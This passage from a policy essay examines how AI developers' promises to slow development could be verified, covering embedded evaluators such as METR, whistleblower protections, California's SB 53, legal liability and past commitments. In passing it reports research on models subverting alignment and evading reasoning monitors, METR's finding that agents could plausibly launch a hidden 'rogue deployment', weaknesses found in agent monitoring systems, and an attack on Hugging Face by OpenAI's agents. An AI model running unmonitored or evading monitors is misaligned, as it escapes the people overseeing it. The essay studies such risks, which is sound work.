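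It is less clear how firmly the arrangement binds Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called it "permanent", while Amodei called it "ongoing". But Anthropic made the offer voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep METR on site. If Anthropic asked the team to leave, METR's strongest sanction would be to tell the public, which would embarrass the company.

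### What the other developers have done

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published protocols cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication, and they require evaluators to work on site in a secure environment.

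The pilots are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Both studies are useful, but neither would reveal whether OpenAI was training faster than it had promised.

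NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that the work was happening at all. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, but fears that OpenAI is backing away from the pledge. OpenAI did agree that Apollo Research could publicly explain the limits of its access. Without such an explanation, outsiders might mistake a narrow study for a general assurance of safety.

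Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but none appears to have announced a resident team. Earlier in 2026, however, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot in which METR tested the four companies' most capable internal models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

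For that study, METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI tools. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies had no editorial control over the rest of what METR published. SpaceXAI was not among the four companies.

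### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious study inside a company so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

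METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

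Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to see.

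METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

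The assessment gave mixed evidence of what evaluators can do. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Of everything METR set out to examine, this division is the most relevant to a promise to slow down, and it is close to the figure that Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures would require every company to publish.

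### Why the evidence stayed secret

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table listing what it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Readers could still have disagreed after full disclosure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

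METR could say all this because it had insisted on the right to do so. In a post of 14 October on its approach to risk assessment, it set out the transparency it expects from companies. It wants to be able to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. A reader of the November assessment therefore knows that there is a gap and roughly what is in it. The terms of METR's work during 2026 varied a good deal:

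| METR's work | Access | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models and other non-public evidence | Any of its own non-public evidence |
| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information |
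| Embedded team at Anthropic, terms of 15 October | Close to an employee's | Only information in narrow, agreed categories |

These formal rights are a poor guide to what a company does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the harshest terms, which gave Anthropic a full veto, but Anthropic removed nothing. The November assessment had better terms but lost most of its key evidence, probably because it dealt with how Anthropic improves its models. The narrower categories announced in October might not have saved much of that evidence, since they include details of model architecture.

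Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern. If METR had published a training method that saves six months of work, every rival could have used it, and the exercise would have sped up development when it was meant to help slow it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

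The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the same trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control between states. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough of its rival's to be confident that the rival is doing the same. But the inspections that provide this confidence may also show the inspecting state where and how to attack. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they won't reach an agreement, even though both would save money by arming less.

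One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter sites that also mattered to Saddam Hussein's personal security. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. Even a government with no banned weapons could have had good reason to keep such inspectors out.

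An independent evaluator can ease the trade-off by seeing everything and sharing only its conclusion. For example, METR's staff might read Anthropic's training code and tell OpenAI only that Anthropic had kept its promise.

An evaluator with access to a company's secrets could leak them. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff hold information about each company that the other would want. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

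METR reports in *Updates* that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target for thieves, including foreign intelligence services.

### The case against relying on METR

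Four days after Amodei's September essay, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not seriously check Anthropic. Gyges objected to METR's social ties, size, funding and lack of authority.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR's handling of the November assessment suggests that it takes the problem seriously but cannot avoid it. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. A stricter organisation would probably have taken the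 person off the project, but few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies want to hire most of them.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. For the November assessment, METR used this free access mostly to analyse data. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should make it less dependent on any one donor or company. None of this proves bias, but a rival that already distrusts Anthropic would want a second evaluator with different funders and personal ties.

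METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's staff have also spent weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

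The objection that the evaluators are too small is harder to answer. METR had about 35 employees in September, and Anthropic has thousands. A team of six can read plans and question researchers, but it cannot follow thousands of training jobs a day. The new money will pay for more staff, and Anthropic has brought in other evaluators. Even so, evaluators on this scale can pursue only a few questions, and a company that wanted to cheat would soon learn which ones. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time would not hold up against a developer determined to game a review.

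Finally, Gyges argues that Anthropic can remove METR. METR has similarly acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly that an industry racing for customers and investors should not police itself, even if Amodei's worries are sincere.

### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors in its October announcement. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently inside the largest ones. They have desks there, attend meetings and get to know the staff, and in these respects the comparison is fair.

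Federal law, by contrast, gives the agency's examiners the power to look into all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. A large bank must undergo a full on-site examination at least once a year. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. If the examiners find a serious problem, the agency can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank and its managers, and bar individuals from the industry.

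METR could not stop Anthropic from dropping the check on its compute midway through the assessment, and could only report that it had happened. A bank that tried to call off part of a regulator's examination would risk a penalty.

The law is also meant to keep examiners from growing too close to a bank. An examiner who has had a senior role in examining a bank must usually wait a year after leaving government before working for it. OpenAI's protocols also contain cooling-off periods, but these are set by contract rather than by law. Banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, so inspectors can do their job even when the companies they inspect fund them. It matters more that banks cannot choose the examiner or withhold the fee. In an experiment in Gujarat, industrial auditors reported pollution more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

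Gyges overstates the contrast in one respect, because bank examiners refer suspected crimes to prosecutors and do not send anyone to prison themselves. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison a lie. That seems unfair, because Amodei cited banking as a precedent for placing outsiders among the staff and did not claim that METR had a regulator's powers. The federal law he proposed in November could give embedded evaluators some of those powers.

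METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings. A bank's examination report and supervisory rating are confidential by law, so customers and rival banks seldom learn what the examiners found. Legal powers also don't guarantee effective supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they identified.

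### Whistleblowers

A company can limit what an evaluator sees, but its own engineers have to know about any large training project. Suppose the company secretly breaks its promise, and each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If six people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 11 percent, which was just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example with T = 5. If 50 people know, the chance is 64 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently and that the company has not chosen its most loyal staff for the project. The number of people who know will also shrink as AI agents take over more of the work.

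Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can help each other. An employee who would never call a journalist might answer a question from an evaluator in the same office, and an evaluator who hears a rumour can look for documents that confirm it. Employees who disclose information risk losing their jobs, and possibly shares worth millions of dollars.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage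 in a single incident. It also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who keeps the chips running and notices a forbidden training run may not be protected.

A more general Californian law protects any employee who tells the authorities about illegal conduct. That helps only if breaking the promise is illegal, and a promise in a chief executive's essay usually has no legal force. A large developer could solve this problem by writing its promise to slow down into its published safety framework, because SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false statements about how it follows that framework. An employee who reported a false claim of compliance would then be reporting a violation of state law.

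A securities law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. A false statement to investors that the company had paused training might qualify as such fraud. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

SB 53 also does not cover contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover both employees and contractors. It would also protect people who report that a company has failed to respond to a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

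Contracts can silence people too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out. A company that wants others to believe its promise to slow down could state publicly that no confidentiality agreement prevents its staff from telling an evaluator or a regulator about a breach, and an honest company would lose almost nothing by doing so.

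### Assessing risk and certifying a promise

So far, evaluators have mostly assessed risk. METR estimates how dangerous a company's models are, or how fast its research is going, and gives a range with each estimate. To certify that a company kept a promise, an evaluator would have to answer a much narrower question, such as whether Anthropic began any pretraining run above a stated size between two dates. The two tasks need different evidence. A company could keep its promise while the risk went up, or break it without putting anyone in much danger.

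Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that the discussion of verification has started too early. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions. Publication would also let competitors copy each other's safety methods and let other scientists spot an evaluator who was too lenient.

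This is persuasive for risk assessments, and it explains why the redactions in November did so much damage. METR was making difficult judgements that readers could not check. Checking a promise about dates or chips takes less judgement. The evaluator could publish one sentence saying that the company had kept its promise, with the period covered, the records examined and any exceptions. Rivals would learn hardly anything from this about how the company trains its models. Redaction would then matter less, but readers would have little except the evaluator's word to rely on, so its independence would become more important.

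No evaluator appears to have published such a certificate yet. METR's November assessment comes closest, but it measured how quickly models were improving and did not compare that speed with any promised limit. METR also finished its fieldwork on 29 October, before the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run began.

That delay would be a good first case. It has a clear subject, it lasts until January at the earliest, and METR's staff already have desks at the company. To certify it, they would need the original training schedule, the job logs for all of Anthropic's chips and the records of any computing power it rents. They would also need Anthropic's agreement not to end the check early.

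## What making a commitment public adds and costs

If METR certified that Anthropic had kept its promise to delay training, it could tell OpenAI and Google in confidence, or it could tell everyone. Confidential confirmation might satisfy the rivals, who have to decide whether to hold back too. Publicity also brings in employees, customers, investors and courts, but it has costs that a private promise avoids. Both depend on which of four things becomes public:

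- the terms, such as "Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model before January";
- the evidence, such as training schedules and the job logs for the company's chips;
- the verdict, meaning a checker's conclusion that the company kept or broke the promise;
- capability levels, meaning how good the company's models are, including those it has not released.

### Common knowledge

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each pause if it were sure that the other two would. An intermediary asks each of them in confidence, all three say yes, and the intermediary tells Anthropic what OpenAI said. If OpenAI doesn't know that Anthropic has heard this, it may expect Anthropic to keep training as a precaution, so OpenAI may keep training too. A public announcement removes this doubt, because each company knows that the others have also seen the promise.

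A small group can have common knowledge without publicity, as three chief executives could through a single telephone call. An announcement mainly helps people who would not be on the call, such as smaller developers, foreign governments and the engineers who would have to carry out the pause. Cotra says that AI companies find it "very tough socially and legally" to share detailed information in private. They learn about each other's safety work mostly from what they publish, and attempts to exchange evidence privately have proved very difficult. Public statements also carry legal risks, since a plaintiff can cite them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

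Publishing the terms of a commitment makes only the promise common knowledge. Rivals also need the checker's verdict to be sure that everyone is keeping it. For safety research, Cotra makes a good case for publishing the evidence too, but rivals don't need to see Anthropic's job logs to believe the verdict if a trustworthy checker has read them.

### Reputation

Amodei relies on reputation in what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He isn't neutral and gives no figures, but competition for researchers is a plausible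 source of pressure, though only on practices that recruits can hear about.

The two-firm example used earlier can include this pressure. A firm caught cheating there loses 18, the value of the cooperation that ends. If the promise was public, exposure also costs the firm some recruits, customers and political goodwill. If that extra loss is F, keeping the promise pays when

q × (18 + F) ≥ T − R

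With T = 20 and R = 3, a private promise holds only if the chance of detection, q, is at least about 0.94. If the promise is public and F = 16, the required chance falls to 17/34, or 0.5. When detection is certain, the largest temptation that can be deterred rises from T = 21 for a private promise to T = 37 for a public one.

Breaking a public promise would hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it would probably lose more than a company that never claimed to be careful. A public promise therefore constrains the careful company more, and that company may wonder how much embarrassment would restrain its rivals.

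### Outsiders and employees

People can recognise a breach of a commitment only if they know its terms. A data-centre technician who sees an enormous computing job start in December has no reason to mention it unless she knows the company promised to wait until January. The same is true of power suppliers, cloud providers and reporters.

Outsiders can also compare successive versions of a promise. Anthropic lists the current and earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and marks the changes in recent versions. Anyone can therefore see that it revised the policy on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026.

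Employees can hold managers to a published commitment more easily than to an internal memo, which managers can quietly rewrite. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the RSP after two and a half years and concluded that it had worked as "an internal forcing function". The RSP required stronger safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons. Staff developed filters to meet this requirement, and the company activated the safeguards in May 2025. This suggests that a written rule can change a company's priorities, although an unpublished rule might have had some of the same effect.

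### Liability for false statements

A company that publishes a promise may also have to answer for it in court. American law generally treats a false statement of fact differently from a broken promise. A company makes a false statement if it says it has not started a training run when it has. But if it promises not to start one before January and then does, courts will usually find a misrepresentation only if it did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. A company that was sincere in November and changed its mind in December may not have misrepresented anything. A promise is therefore easier to enforce if the company must also confirm every month that it is still keeping it, because each confirmation is a statement of fact.

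Federal consumer-protection law bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their choices. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke their privacy policies. The first breach may cost a company little. When Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, it accepted an order but paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

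A promise about training is further removed from the product, so someone who pays for Claude's answers may not care when Anthropic trains the next model. However, Amodei's account of the Race to the Top would help the FTC argue that such a promise is material, because a claim is more likely to be material if customers choose a company for its responsible practices.

California has its own laws against unfair competition and false advertising, which can apply to statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public replies to critics of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, and Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year without a court deciding whether it had misled anyone. The state has since limited private suits under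 these laws to plaintiffs who lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

Securities law became more important when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Investors can sue over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, but they must prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts often dismiss suits over general aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. But after an explosion in a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, a judge allowed a suit by investors who said the company had misrepresented its safety record, including its published accident rate. The case settled for $265 million.

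"We take safety seriously" is like Hewlett-Packard's code, while "we have started no pretraining run since 1 November" is like Massey's accident rate. A listed company also has some protection against private suits over its plans and forecasts, especially if it gives a meaningful warning of what might change them.

Investors are poorly suited to enforce a promise to slow down, because a breach might make them richer. If Anthropic turned out to have secretly trained a better model, its share price could rise, and shareholders would have no loss to sue over. They would have a case only if the scandal reduced the company's value by more than the model increased it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without showing that investors lost money, but its job is to protect investors rather than to control the speed of AI development.

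### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is aimed more directly at AI companies. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

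SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. A fine of this size would not deter a company that expected to gain a decisive lead, though a lawsuit could harm its reputation much more than its finances.

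The company also chooses what goes into the framework. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. If Anthropic put a promise to slow down only in the RSP, breaking it might not violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework. A misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

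Even a promise made under SB 53 lasts only until the company amends it, because the law lets the company justify a change after making it. Developers could fix this themselves by promising, say, 90 days' public notice before withdrawing. Rivals could then respond before the company gained anything, which would remove most of the temptation to withdraw.

### What publicity costs

Publishing evidence can give away secrets. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A company that described exactly how it protects its model weights would also help people trying to steal them.

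The prospect of public criticism and lawsuits can lead companies to make weaker promises. While Kasky's case was before the courts, Nike decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. A company's lawyers may prefer "we aim to pace development responsibly" to a date and a number. Anthropic now describes many of its safety plans as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. It says it will publicly grade its progress on them, but one goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, and it would be hard to say what would count as failing to launch one.

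A company may also keep a bad rule because dropping it would hurt its reputation. A compute limit set in January might be pointless by December, once better algorithms let researchers get better results with less compute. Critics would still call any change a retreat, and sometimes they would be right.

Strict rules can distort a company's judgement of its own models. Williams and Freund explain that under the old RSP, reaching a higher capability threshold could oblige Anthropic to introduce very expensive safeguards or even to pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had done so. A private rule would create the same incentive, but the stakes are higher if the declaration would attract press coverage.

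Information about capabilities can make rivals race harder if it shows that they are close and a small lead is valuable. It can also help companies collude, much as Danish concrete makers charged more after the government published their prices. A public false alarm harms an honest company in a way that a private question from an inspector would not.

These costs do not all come from publishing the same thing:

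| What becomes public | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Common knowledge of the promise; recognition of breaches by staff and outsiders; legal liability | Vague wording; pressure to keep a bad rule |
| Verdict | Common knowledge that companies comply; loss of reputation if they do not | Harm from a mistaken accusation |
| Evidence | Independent tests of the verdict and of the checker | Loss of training and security secrets |
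| Capability levels | Warning governments and the public how close a danger is | A faster race if rivals learn that they are close |

The case for publishing a commitment's terms is strong, since they reveal little and most of the benefits of publicity depend on them. The case for publishing capability levels is the most doubtful. Governments need to know if a model is close to automating AI research, and the public arguably does too, but neither needs that information to tell whether a company has kept a promise about dates or chips.

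### Showing the evidence only to a checker

A company can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing its terms, showing the evidence to a trusted checker and letting the checker publish the verdict. The checker can also ask about an odd record in private before accusing anyone.

SB 53 uses part of this design. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the office keeps it confidential. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers had removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. But the office does not have to publish a verdict on the assessments, so neither rivals nor the public learn whether they were any good.

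METR's reviews of Anthropic show how a reviewer can improve the information the public gets. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative public figure for the speed-up than "less than two". When METR criticised an earlier report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and explained how they differed.

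A favourable verdict reassures rivals more when the checker is independent of the company. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a company is keeping its promise, and the checker always clears honest companies. If the checker also clears one cheat in five, a favourable verdict raises the rival's confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 95 percent. If the checker is too friendly and clears nine cheats in ten, confidence rises only to 82 percent. Favourable verdicts from two checkers who each clear one cheat in five would raise it to 99 percent, provided the checkers' errors are independent of each other.

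Outsiders who see only verdicts can't easily tell these checkers apart, which is one reason Cotra wants the evidence published. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader of METR's report could interpret the events about as well as she can.

Publishing records after a delay would reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records now and the full records two years later, when most of the training methods would be out of date. Scientists could then check the earlier verdict, and a lenient checker would know that its work would eventually become public. The release would come too late to stop a breach, and some security details would have to stay secret for longer.

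The evaluator checking a company's commitment should also publish its verdicts on fixed dates. If the company can postpone a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it is late because the evaluator is busy or because the company broke its commitment. With a fixed schedule, rivals can treat a missing verdict as a warning.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies had been making public promises for several years before 2026, mostly with no one assigned to check them. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024.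 Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67, and Apple 13. The results varied much more between topics:

| Commitment or indicator | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed only because they made no such models |
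| Outside reporting of security flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing safety information with government | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 22.9 percent for protecting model weights, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent.

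All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. None met the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI. This is roughly what one would expect if companies kept the promises that suited them. But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Scores can also be too high. Meta met the indicator on protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

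The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better. Many of the commitments were also vague, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, apply to the companies that can carry them out, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

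### Seoul and OpenAI's 20 percent

The next major promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was nominally a public promise to pause by most of the leading developers, but each company chose its own thresholds.

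Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Outsiders could make the accusation because the promises were public, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken them.

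In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise much like a modern compute commitment. It would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The words "to date" fixed the amount while OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing. If its total compute tripled every year, the promised compute would be only about 2 percent of the total after two years.

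Even so, the team did not get what it expected. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20 percent. The promise had no published schedule or auditor, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when staff left and talked. The published figure did help outsiders interpret what they heard, because "struggling for compute" would otherwise have sounded like an ordinary complaint about budgets.

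### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained one of the best-known promises in the industry. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026.

The promise had always been conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the promise was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

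Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether models had passed the thresholds, so its case was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security against the most skilled state hackers. An executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

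Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards but moves stronger security against state hackers into the recommendations. It also raises the threshold for AI that can do AI research. The old policy imposed extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In return, Anthropic promised a roadmap of safety goals and a detailed risk report every three to six months.

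According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that a company blaming a collective problem ought to push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have kept more promises with little sacrifice, such as a commitment to minimum spending on safety.

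They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and thought that keeping the promise and then using the exception would have been worse, because it would have tempted the company to understate the risks. The risk reports were also better than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted in August that he had been wrong to doubt them, because Anthropic was voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

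Anthropic still abandoned its public promise, but publicity made it do so openly and explain itself, whereas OpenAI simply never delivered the 20 percent it had promised. For a rival deciding whether to slow down, an open withdrawal is much better than a secret one, though still much worse than a promise that holds. Some public promises have held. In August 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks over dangerous cyber capabilities, as it had promised, though it lost far less by doing so than Anthropic thought it would lose by stopping alone while its competitors continued.

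## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree on pace

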